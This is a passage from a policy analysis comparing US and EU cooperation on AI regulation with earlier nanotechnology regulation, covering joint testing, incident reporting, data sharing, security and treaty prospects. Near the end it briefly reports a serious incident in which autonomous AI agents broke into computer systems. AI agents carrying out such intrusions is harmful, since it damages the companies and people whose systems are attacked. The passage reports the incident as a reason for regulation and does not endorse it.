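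Some accounts were more hopeful. In Digital Journal's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules, says EU tech chief* (2026), Virkkunen played down the difference between the two sides, pointing to the role of American courts. In *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, Scott (2026) agreed that policies were moving closer, including on AI, but found that distrust was blocking cooperation even on less political digital subjects. Scott attributed much of this distrust to the American attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026. If that is right, the main obstacle lies outside technology policy, and better shared tests would do little to remove it.

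### How AI cooperation compares with nanotechnology

ISO took about four years to produce the first international standards on nanotechnology terms. US and EU experts produced their list of AI terms in less than six months, but it lacks the standing that ISO standards have in trade law.

The AI roadmap included plans for tests that would work in both the US and the EU, but unlike the OECD's system for safety data, it did not commit either side to accept the other's results. A developer could therefore satisfy the American government before release and still have to satisfy the EU's AI Office afterwards.

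Reporting has gone further in AI than in nanotechnology, where the EU rejected a register and the American rule drew few reports. The AI Office can now question developers directly, and California requires incident reports, but these advances came through separate laws rather than cooperation. Both systems still depend heavily on companies' own accounts. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers that asks the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about matters such as computing power and test results.

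The two cases look most alike in their handling of confidential data. The 2009 report had recommended sharing companies' test results, but the transatlantic trade talks ended without an arrangement to do so, and the AI roadmap did not provide for one either. The roadmap's public collection of methods would be useful, but it would not give a regulator in Brussels access to what a company told a regulator in Washington. The Trade and Technology Council did set up a channel for exchanging information about government support for semiconductor makers, so governments could share sensitive economic information in that forum, at least when they owned it.

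The US and the EU both have stronger binding controls on AI than they had on nanotechnology, but they developed them separately. The EU can order a model off its market, and the US has already used export controls to force a withdrawal. In nanotechnology, the sharpest difference between them was over labels and pre-sale notices, which did not cut off access to a whole class of leading products.

Neither nanotechnology nor AI has led to a treaty, though the reasons differ. In 2009 hardly anyone interviewed for the Chatham House report wanted one. In 2026 many European governments want an international body for AI, but the US government does not.

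### How far the comparison holds

AI and nanotechnology pose similar scientific problems. AI systems vary in design and setting, much as nanomaterials vary in form. The 2022 roadmap warned that accuracy alone cannot show whether an AI system is acceptable to deploy. In both fields, regulators faced uncertain risks, immature tests and disputed definitions, and companies held much of the relevant information as trade secrets. These similarities make nanotechnology a fair guide to how slowly joint testing can develop, but the differences between the two fields matter more for predicting what governments will do.

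Advanced AI has only a few main developers, most of them American. The AI Office can identify and write to each of them, which no regulator could do with the thousands of companies that handled nanomaterials. The failure of voluntary reporting in nanotechnology is therefore weaker evidence that it would fail for AI, because a voluntary scheme for six well-known companies is easier to organize and monitor. But agreement on binding rules is harder than the nanotechnology case suggests, because both sides had nanomaterials industries, whereas EU rules on advanced AI fall mainly on American firms.

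The OECD was still adapting its test methods for nanomaterials in 2017, 11 years after it set up its working party. AI changes faster, with developers releasing new models several times a year. If tests for AI took as long to develop, they would apply to systems that nobody used any more. This gives even more reason to doubt that governments can finish the science before they write rules.

The 2009 report did not deal with national security, and governments could publish most of what they learned about toxicity. Tests of whether a model can break into computer systems may produce information that helps attackers, so open cooperation like the OECD's is a poor model for the most dangerous capabilities. Security could also bring allies together, because an attack by AI agents in one country can harm companies in another. But a government may act alone when it sees a threat, as the United States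 did with its export controls of June 2026.

The EU wrote the AI Act specifically for AI, with its own definitions, office and penalties, whereas both sides regulated nanomaterials mostly by adapting older laws. The closest earlier parallel is the EU's cosmetics rules, which the United States did not copy. That precedent fits American federal policy on AI fairly well, but it fits the states badly because California, New York and Illinois have adopted duties that overlap with the EU's. Breggin had expected shared science to lead to similar rules, but these states adopted theirs even though the joint technical work had faded.

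AI regulators have a documented serious incident to investigate, a break-in by autonomous agents, whereas the 2009 report identified no actual harm from nanomaterials. This gives less reason to expect demand for AI rules to fade as knowledge improves, as it did in the European debate over a register. It also makes Abbott and colleagues' warning about waiting for an accident more relevant.

So far the incidents have increased European demand for joint rules but have not persuaded the US administration. According to Uuk's November summary of a Financial Times report, Brussels hoped the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would make agreement more likely. Von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with Congress, but said it would take time.
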